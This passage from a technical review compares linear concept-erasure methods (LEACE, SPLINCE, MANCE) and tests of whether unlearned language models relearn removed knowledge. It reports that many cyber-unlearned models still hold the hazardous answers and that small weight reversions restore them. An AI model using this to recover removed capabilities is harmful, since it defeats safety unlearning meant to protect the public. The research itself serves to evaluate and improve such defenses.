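|1 - accuracy on these examples / clean classifier's accuracy on them|

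An accuracy of 60%, compared with 80% for a clean classifier, gives a score of 0.25, and a score of zero means no measured reliance on the concept. Adversarial training lowered the score on contradictions but left it well above zero. It made no significant difference on either tweet task, and it made some clean classifiers start relying on the concept.

These results also weaken conclusions drawn from amnesic probing with INLP, because task accuracy can drop even when the model never used the concept. The theory covers only probe-based methods and predates LEACE, but LEACE can also fail the clean-classifier test. In the example with h = (y, z), LEACE changes the first coordinate from 1 to 0.2 for male surgeons, even though that coordinate contains no gender information beyond what profession implies.

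This happens because Kumar and colleagues want to remove only the features that would change if the concept changed. In that example, deleting the second coordinate would be enough for their goal, even though the remaining profession label predicts gender 90% of the time. Linear guardedness also requires removing the information that allows this prediction. Someone who wants a fair hiring classifier therefore needs a different edit from someone who wants to hide gender from a linear probe.

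Removal also damages more than the target concept in BERT. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues removed coarse part of speech and measured the change in word-prediction accuracy for each category of word. INLP lowered accuracy on nouns by 16.2 points and on prepositions and similar words by 21.7, whereas LEACE raised it by 0.9 and 8.7 points. Accuracy on determiners fell by 79.4 points with INLP and 67.7 with LEACE. Some categories contain very few words, so the smaller differences may be noise.

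### SPLINCE: keeping the task's covariance

Even when an edit has to delete the mean difference, we can still choose where to put the information that remains. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduced SPLINCE, which places that information so that the state's covariance with a task label stays exactly the same.

Let c = Cov(h, z) be the state's covariance with the concept and t = Cov(h, y) its covariance with the task. An edit h' = Ph + b changes these to Pc and Pt, so SPLINCE needs

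Pc = 0 and Pt = t

The first condition gives linear guardedness and the second protects the task. Among the edits that satisfy both, SPLINCE makes the smallest mean squared change to the states. When c and t are single vectors, one can derive that edit in three steps:

1. The amount that the edit subtracts, (I - P)(h - m), where m is the overall mean, must have covariance c with the concept and zero covariance with the task.
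2. Any part of this amount at right angles to c makes the edit larger without helping to meet either condition. The best edit therefore subtracts only multiples of c: h' = h - c[w·(h - m)].
3. The conditions become w·c = 1 and w·t = 0. The mean squared change is ‖c‖² times the variance of w·h, so the best w is the one that satisfies both conditions with the least variance.

LEACE uses the same formula without the condition w·t = 0. Both methods are oblique projections that remove the concept along the same direction, but SPLINCE measures the concept with a readout that has no covariance with the task.

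In the noise-free example with h = (y, z), c = (0.8, 1) and t = (1, 0.8), and SPLINCE gives

h' = [(y - 0.8z)/0.36] × (1, 0.8)

Suppose a frozen classifier multiplies the first coordinate by 4 and converts the result into the probability that the person is a surgeon. The table compares the edits for a male surgeon.

| Edit | First coordinate | Probability of "surgeon" | Mean squared change over all states |
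|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 98% | 0 |
| Projecting out the mean difference | 0.12 | 62% | 1.78 |
| LEACE | 0.20 | 69% | 1.64 |
| SPLINCE | 0.56 | 90% | 4.56 |

SPLINCE protects the frozen classifier best, but its edit is almost three times as large as LEACE's. It also moves female surgeons to 5 on a coordinate that never exceeded 1 in the original data. The edit is larger because SPLINCE divides r by 0.36, which is 1 minus the squared correlation between the labels. If the correlation were 0.98, the division would make r about 25 times as large. If c and t are parallel, no edit can satisfy both conditions.

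Holstege and colleagues report that SPLINCE outperformed competing erasers on WinoBias and on short biographies labelled with profession and gender. This advantage depends on how the edited states are used. SPLINCE, LEACE and plain projection along the mean difference all delete the direction c. After any of the three, the scores a linear classifier can compute from the edited states are exactly those of the form u·h plus a constant, with u·c = 0. A newly trained linear classifier can therefore reach the same lowest loss with all three and, if the best solution is unique, makes the same predictions.

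This equivalence requires full retraining with no penalty on large weights. In the example, a linear readout needs weights about 3.6 times as large to get the same score from LEACE's states as from SPLINCE's, so a penalty on squared weights would be 12.7 times as large. The choice between LEACE and SPLINCE also matters for a frozen classifier and for a transformer's own later layers. It doesn't help in the noisy case above, where every edit that deletes c leaves only multiples of r and the best accuracy is 66.0% for each edit.

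### MANCE: staying near natural states

States that no ordinary input produces, such as the female surgeons at 5, may cause problems in later layers. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) start from the hypothesis that natural states lie near a manifold, a possibly curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the full space. They predict that an edit that stays on this surface will damage other concepts less than one that leaves it, if both have the same effect on the target concept.

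MANCE applies many small edits to each state. In each round it does the following:

1. It finds the state's nearest neighbours among unedited states and computes the main directions in which they vary. These approximate the surface near the state.
2. It takes the gradient of an MLP probe's prediction, which gives the direction in which the prediction changes fastest, and keeps only the part along the neighbours' main directions. It gives more weight to directions in which the neighbours vary more.
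3. With the result rescaled to a unit vector u, it computes h' = h - λ(h·u)u, and limits the size of the move to a fixed fraction of the average distance to the neighbours.

It trains a new probe every eight rounds, because removing the easiest signal can expose another.

For example, if the gradient is (0.6, 0.8, 0) but the neighbours vary only along the first coordinate, u is (1, 0, 0) and the second coordinate stays the same. This protects whatever the second coordinate encodes, but the step can't remove concept information stored there. Tight, well-separated classes could create this problem, because a state's neighbours would all have the same concept value. That may be why MANCE works better after LEACE has removed the difference between the class means, a combination Avitan and colleagues call MANCE+. MANCE++ also removes the main difference between the classes' covariances before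 running MANCE.

The step is plain projection when λ = 1, but the average λ in MANCE++ was about 29, so some steps must move a state far past zero along u.

The text experiments covered gender, sycophancy and safety at the middle layer of 13 language models. The smallest model had 0.5 billion parameters, several times as many as GPT-2 small. Each concept had a control task, such as predicting profession when the concept was gender. The table shows how many percentage points above the majority-class baseline a new MLP probe scored on average, when an edit could lower control accuracy by at most 1 or 5 points. Each average covers only the settings that stayed within the limit, and the number in brackets shows how many of the 39 did.

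| Edit | Limit of 1 point | Limit of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 (38) | 18.6 (39) |
| LEACE with covariance matching | 9.6 (30) | 8.9 (38) |
| INLP | 14.1 (38) | 13.7 (39) |
| Obliviator | 4.3 (39) | 4.0 (39) |
| MANCE | 5.3 (35) | 1.8 (39) |
| MANCE+ | 1.4 (38) | 0.7 (39) |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 (33) | 0.0 (38) |
| MANCE++ without the manifold constraint | 5.7 (20) | 10.0 (32) |

MANCE++ removed more than MANCE+ under the looser limit, but exceeded the tighter limit in more settings. The last row suggests that constraining the steps helps. However, that version also replaced the limit on each state's movement with one fixed λ, so we can't tell how much of the benefit comes from the manifold and how much from smaller moves. The comparison with Obliviator is also uncertain, because another summary in the same paper puts Obliviator within the 1-point limit in only 13 settings.

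The near-zero scores probably overstate the removal. For gender, MANCE++ brought the probe to chance in 12 of 13 models, while profession accuracy fell by at most 5 points. Avitan and colleagues describe profession and gender as strongly correlated in this data. If some professions are mostly male and others mostly female, a probe could infer gender from profession and should beat the majority-class baseline. Their probe had 128 hidden units and trained for at most 200 steps, so it may have failed to learn this relationship. They also appear to have chosen the best round using the same test scores they report, which would make the results look better than they would on new data.

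Correlation also limited removal in the image experiments. MANCE++ stayed within a 3-point limit for all 40 facial attributes when the control attributes had little correlation with the target, and for 34 when they were strongly correlated with it.

### Zero, the mean or another value

Plain projection sets the component along v to zero, but an edit can set it to any constant a:

h' = h - (h·v)v + av

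The choice of a doesn't change how much information is left, because adding the same vector to every state is reversible, but it does affect the output of the model's later layers.

The mean squared change is

Var(h·v) + (m·v - a)²

which is smallest when a is the mean component, m·v. Suppose that the component is 8 without the concept and 12 with it, and that the two cases are equally common. The variance is 4 and the mean is 10.

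| New component | Mean squared change | What later layers receive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 104 | A value far outside the usual range |
| 10, the mean | 4 | A value between the two classes |
| 8, the value without the concept | 8 | The usual value when the concept is absent |

Setting the component to zero can make later layers behave in new ways. For instance, an MLP unit that computes ReLU(5 - x) outputs 0 for both original values but 5 when x is zero. Setting the component to its mean avoids this, and is the natural default when zero is far from the data. LEACE and SPLINCE both preserve the overall mean. However, no original state in this example has a component equal to the mean, 10, so that value may not have a neutral effect on later layers.

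Moving every state to the value for "concept absent" leaves half of them unchanged and gives later layers the kind of input they normally receive. This suits a concept such as a backdoor trigger, which is normally absent. For gender, the same edit would make the model treat everyone as a man or everyone as a woman. A linear probe might then fail to detect gender while the model's answers became more biased.

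Setting the component to a nonzero value also limits how much the model enlarges the rest of the state when it rescales the state to length 1. For a state of length 1 with a cosine of 0.99 to v, zeroing the component caused rescaling to enlarge the remainder 7.1 times. Setting the component to 0.5 instead gives a state of length 0.52, so rescaling enlarges the remainder only 1.9 times. If the component is set to a positive value a, the enlargement can't exceed 1/a.

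### The methods compared

The table assumes that each method has enough data to estimate what it removes. Every method that guards the concept across a whole dataset also removes some information about tasks correlated with that concept.

| Method | Removes | Leaves | Damages | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projecting out the mean difference | Linear information about a two-valued concept | Nonlinear information | Correlated features; also shifts the overall mean | Concept |
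| INLP | The directions of successive probes | Nonlinear information, and linear information if it stops early | Many unrelated features | Concept |
| RLACE | The directions whose removal most hurts a linear probe | Nonlinear information | Correlated features | Concept |
| LEACE | All linear information | Nonlinear information | Correlated features, with the smallest affine edit | Concept |
| SPLINCE | All linear information | Nonlinear information | Features other than the chosen task, through a larger edit than LEACE's | Concept and task |
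| Concept scrubbing | Linear information at every layer's input | Nonlinear information and clues about neighbouring words | Text prediction, sometimes severely | Concept, for every token |
| KRaM | Class differences that its network learns to mix | Anything the training misses | Correlated tasks, more than LEACE did in one test | Concept |
| Obliviator | Statistical dependence on the concept | Any dependence that remains when training stops | Correlated features | Concept; task labels optional |
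| MANCE++ | Differences in means, the main difference in covariances, and what MLP probes find | What a stronger probe could find | Control tasks, up to a chosen limit; other tasks unmeasured | Concept, plus a control task to choose when to stop |
| Projecting out an anchored axis | The component on the reserved axis | Anything stored off the axis | Concepts that share the axis, such as cyan in the autoencoder | A few noisy concept labels during training |
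| Gradient routing | What the reserved part of the network learned | What unlabelled examples taught the rest | Varies; needs measuring after deletion | Concept labels during training, preferably early |

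## What further training can recover

Further training can bring a removed concept back in two ways. If someone projects the concept out of a finished model's weights, training on new text can rebuild it from whatever information the edit left. If the projection stays in place during training, the deleted direction can't carry any information, but earlier layers can learn to write the concept along other directions.

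### Why fast relearning is ambiguous

If an edited model relearns a concept from a few examples, much of the concept may have survived the edit. A model with two weights shows why. Let x be the concept's value, with mean 0 and variance 1. An encoder multiplies x by a, and a final layer multiplies the result by b. The correct output is x, so training has to bring ab to 1.

Suppose an edit sets b to zero and leaves a at 1. The output no longer depends on the concept, but the encoder still passes it on. Under gradient descent on half the squared error, ab reaches 0.5 after 0.60 units of time (the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate). A model that starts with both weights at 0.1 takes 2.30 units. The edited model gets there almost four times as fast because it only has to relearn b.

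A model that never learned the concept could also start with *a* close to 1, because it has learned a feature that serves nearly the same function. For example, a model that has learned orange and magenta may need very few examples to learn red. The new training data also teaches the concept to any model trained on it. The edited model should therefore be compared with a model that never learned the concept and is trained on the same data for the same number of steps. Only the edited model's advantage over that model is evidence of leftover information.

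### Controlled relearning tests

Researchers can rarely keep a natural concept such as gender out of a model's original training data, so some tests use invented facts. As *reversing unlearning with compression techniques* explains, the TOFU benchmark consists of questions and answers about fictional authors, so no model could have learned about them in earlier training. Researchers train one model on all the authors, then use an unlearning method to try to remove what it learned about 10% of them. They train another model on only the remaining 90% to show what perfect removal would look like.

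Deeb and Roger proposed a different control in 2024. They retrain the model on some of the removed facts, then test it on other removed facts that nobody could guess from the first set. Since the retraining data doesn't contain the test answers, a model that gets them right must have kept them in its weights. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* lists three of the methods they tested:

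- Gradient difference trains the model to do worse on the unwanted text and to keep doing well on other text.
- RMU disturbs the model's internal states on harmful prompts.
- Random incorrect answer trains the model on wrong answers.

Retraining brought accuracy on the test facts back to 88% of its original level, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR)* (2025) uses the same kind of split to test a method designed to resist relearning.

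This split works for separate facts but not for most of the concepts that people project out. Knowing one author's birthplace doesn't reveal another's, but a few sentences about men and women can teach a model to handle many other sentences about them. A model may therefore succeed on new examples of such a concept through ordinary generalisation, so the comparison with a model that never learned the concept is still necessary.

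*Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* fine-tunes an unlearned Llama model on unrelated data and gives the original model the same fine-tuning. If both models improve equally, fine-tuning may just have made them better at the test. This comparison helps separate recovered knowledge from general improvement, but because the original model always had the knowledge, it doesn't show how the same fine-tuning would affect a model that never had it.

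Comparing losses within one model can show whether removal had a lasting effect. jacob g w describes an experiment in which training concentrated virology in one part of a network and the experimenters then deleted that part. They retrained the model 12 times with different data. Loss on general educational text returned almost to its value before deletion, but loss on virology stayed about 0.1 nats higher (a nat is about 1.44 bits). General damage should have affected both kinds of text, so the deletion probably removed something specific to virology. How much virology remained is unclear without a comparison model that never learned any. *selective gradient masking* reports that removed capabilities took seven times as much retraining to return after a variant of gradient routing as after conventional unlearning.

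None of these tests covers relearning after projection in a small transformer, where the full comparison would take little compute. With Fraser's colour equations, for instance, one could train a second model on every equation that doesn't involve red. One could then train both this model and the projected one on the same few red equations, and compare how fast they improve on new red equations.

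### Traces in the token embeddings

Many weight edits change only the MLPs, which leaves the token embeddings as a starting point for relearning. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) tested whether editing the embeddings too makes relearning harder. Their tests covered 18 topics, from Harry Potter to the Second World War, in models of 2 and 8 billion parameters.

The EMBER method first expresses token embeddings as sums of shared features. Tokens such as "Harry", "Hogwarts" and "wand" might share one feature. EMBER then subtracts the topic's features from the embeddings of at most 0.14% of the vocabulary. Unlike plain projection, this keeps what other features contribute along the same directions.

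One of the methods that Suslik and colleagues combined with EMBER projects topic directions out of the MLP weights, which is close to the subject of this report. On four-option questions about the topic, where guessing scores 25%, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 43.8% after this edit alone. Adding EMBER lowered its accuracy to 29.1%. In the smaller model, Gemma, adding EMBER lowered accuracy from 43.7% to 37.7%. The combined edits reduced accuracy on questions about related topics slightly less than the MLP edit alone.

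The difference was larger after relearning. Suslik and colleagues fine-tuned the edited Llama models on a small set of paragraphs about the topic. Models edited with earlier methods returned to an accuracy of 70% to 76%, which is 45 to 51 points above guessing, while those given the combined edit reached 35%, or 10 points above guessing.

All the models received the same kind of fine-tuning, so what the paragraphs taught can't easily explain this gap. It could explain some or all of the remaining 10 points, but only a test on a model that never learned the concept could settle this. The gap also doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. The questions use many of the edited tokens, and a model may relearn slowly because those tokens have become harder to interpret. But such damage doesn't fully explain the results before relearning. In Llama, EMBER alone lowered accuracy to 45.8%, while adding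 noise to the same embeddings left it at 76.9% and replacing them with an average left it at 69.6%.

### Twenty-three models after unlearning

Methods other than relearning can also show that knowledge remains. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined public models that other groups had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. They concluded that most of the unlearning methods appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

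The test set, WMDP-cyber, has 1,987 multiple-choice questions. According to Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026), the unlearned models' accuracy on the standard test had dropped towards chance. Shone and Dunlap also compared the probabilities each model assigned to the text of the possible answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still ranked first on most of the questions the original model had answered correctly.

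Infobae describes two ways in which the methods lowered the standard score. In some models, certain neurons responded 20 to 100 times as strongly to cybersecurity text as they had before unlearning, and their output disrupted how the model calculated the answer. In others, the middle layers still seemed to compute the answer, but the last layers suppressed it. Undoing a small, well-chosen part of the change restored lost answers in some models, whereas undoing a random part had almost no effect.

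These results don't transfer directly to projection. The methods Infobae names, including gradient ascent and three relatives, NPO, SimNPO and TAR, retrain the weights instead of projecting out a direction. Retraining can teach a model to add interference without deleting anything, while a projection always deletes a component.

A model that never learned the facts might still score above 25% on the ranking test. Shone and Dunlap selected questions that the original model got right, and for some of those, the correct answer may be more plausible than the others even without knowledge of the facts. Undoing part of the change provides evidence that doesn't have this problem, because it brings back answers that the unlearned model had stopped ranking first.

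Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) likewise found that models that seemed to have forgotten information on standard tests could still reveal it when asked different questions. Inc. Russia points out in its report on the Anthropic study that such findings concern particular models and methods and don't prove that complete removal is impossible.

### Training around a projection

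Leaving the projection in place during training deletes the component along v at every step, but this may be less safe than it seems. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), by Fel, Kowal and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire, works out what happens.

Their simplest model is linear and has two layers. An encoder turns the input x into z = Wx, the projection P = I - vvᵀ deletes the component along v, and a final layer computes

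ŷ = wᵀPWx

Let δ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the output ŷ on each example. Small changes dw and dW in the weights change the average loss by

E[δ(dwᵀPWx + wᵀP dW x)]

Gradient descent moves against this change, so the weights move at the rates

dw/dt = -PW E(δx)

dW/dt = -(Pw) E(δx)ᵀ

Suppose that x₂ is the input that carries the concept. The encoder writes it to the state along W₂, the second column of W, which changes at the rate

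dW₂/dt = -(Pw) E(δx₂)

Since v·Pw = 0, further training doesn't change the component of W₂ along v. Any growth in W₂ is along Pw, the part of the final layer's weights that the projection doesn't block. This growth starts immediately if the error is correlated with the concept, as it will be if the task depends on the concept, and stops when that correlation reaches zero.

For example, let x₁ and x₂ be independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the correct output be x₁ + 2x₂. The encoder writes x₂ to the first coordinate and x₁ to the second, and the final layer has weights w = (2, 1), so the unedited model is always right. Projecting out v = (1, 0) reduces the output to x₁. With half the squared error as the loss, δ is -2x₂ and E(δx₂) is -2. Since Pw = (0, 1), the encoder starts to write x₂ along (0, 1) at a rate of 2. After one step with a learning rate of 0.01, the final layer receives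 x₁ + 0.02x₂ on the second coordinate. Training can continue until that coordinate contains a multiple of x₁ + 2x₂ and the model is always right again, even with the projection in place.

The same equations apply if someone projects v out of the encoder's weights once and then trains without the projection. W₂ starts at (0, 0) and moves at the rate -w E(δx₂) = (4, 2), mostly along the old direction, because the final layer still has its largest weight there. At first, x₂ returns to the output at a rate of 10. Keeping the projection in place reduces this initial rate to 2 but doesn't stop the recovery.

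The new copy of the concept also shares a direction with a useful feature, x₁. If a researcher notices the copy and projects out (0, 1) as well, that removes x₁ too. Fel and colleagues found that the two directions slowly separate as training continues, so a later edit does less damage than an early one.

The residual stream gives more layers a chance to rebuild the concept. Because each layer adds its output to the stream, the training signal from above the projection passes unchanged along the stream to every layer below, and the layers in between add their own contributions. If each layer ends in a linear map, only the last layer before the projection has a frozen component along v. The gradients for earlier layers also pass through later layers, which can give them a component along v. An earlier layer can therefore learn to write the concept along v, and a later one can move it to another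 direction before the projection.

### Refitting the projection

One response is to find the concept's new direction every few training steps and project that out instead. Fel and colleagues tested this in a small residual network with one ReLU layer below the projection and one above it. The best possible accuracy on the network's task was 0.806 with the concept and 0.652 without it.

| Interval between refits | R² of a linear probe for the concept | Accuracy just after another erasure |
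|---|---|---|
| 20 steps or more | 0.90 to 0.93 | About 0.50 |
| 10 steps or fewer | At most 0.014 | 0.80 |

When refits were infrequent, the network rebuilt the concept in linear form between them. Another erasure then lowered accuracy below the floor of 0.652, because it also removed features that shared the rebuilt direction.

With frequent refits, a linear probe found almost nothing, but an MLP probe recovered the concept with an R² of 0.99. Relative to the best accuracy with the concept, the retained share after another erasure was

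(0.80 - 0.652)/(0.806 - 0.652) ≈ 96%

The network had stored the concept approximately as a product with another feature. A single ReLU unit already produces something like this. Let b be the concept and a the other feature. The part of ReLU(a + b) that changes sign with b is ½(b + m), where

m = ½(|a + b| - |a - b|)

If a is 2 or -2 and b is 1 or -1, m is 1 when their signs match and -1 when they don't. When the two signs of a are equally common, m averages zero for either value of b, so a linear eraser removes b but leaves m. A later layer that also receives the sign of a can recover b from m.

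This nonlinear information existed before any refitting, since an MLP probe reached an R² of 0.98 just after the first erasure. Refitting changed which form of the concept the network learned to use. The linear copy grew quickly but was deleted at every refit, while the nonlinear copy remained and the layer above gradually learned to use it. When Fel and colleagues removed that layer, leaving only a linear readout, the information was still present but accuracy fell to 0.50.

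The refitting results come from one run of a toy network, so the thresholds of 10 and 20 steps have no general significance. DINOv2, a vision transformer with a state of 384 numbers, shows a similar pattern. Fel and colleagues trained it to tell land birds from water birds in photographs where the background always matched the bird, and applied LEACE to the background at layer 9. A newly trained linear probe at that layer had an AUROC of 0.59 for the background, while a nonlinear probe stayed above 0.98. Linear probes could read the background again within two layers.

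When Fel and colleagues applied the erasers at the last layer instead, the nonlinear probe also failed, which they interpret as real erasure. Training around a projection can therefore remove a concept.

Freezing every layer below the projection prevents the rewriting. In the linear example, W then can't change, so x₂ never reaches the final layer. With DINOv2 frozen below the edit, the erasers brought accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds close to that of a model trained on balanced photographs. But freezing doesn't remove nonlinear information already in the state, and the layers above the projection can still learn to use it.
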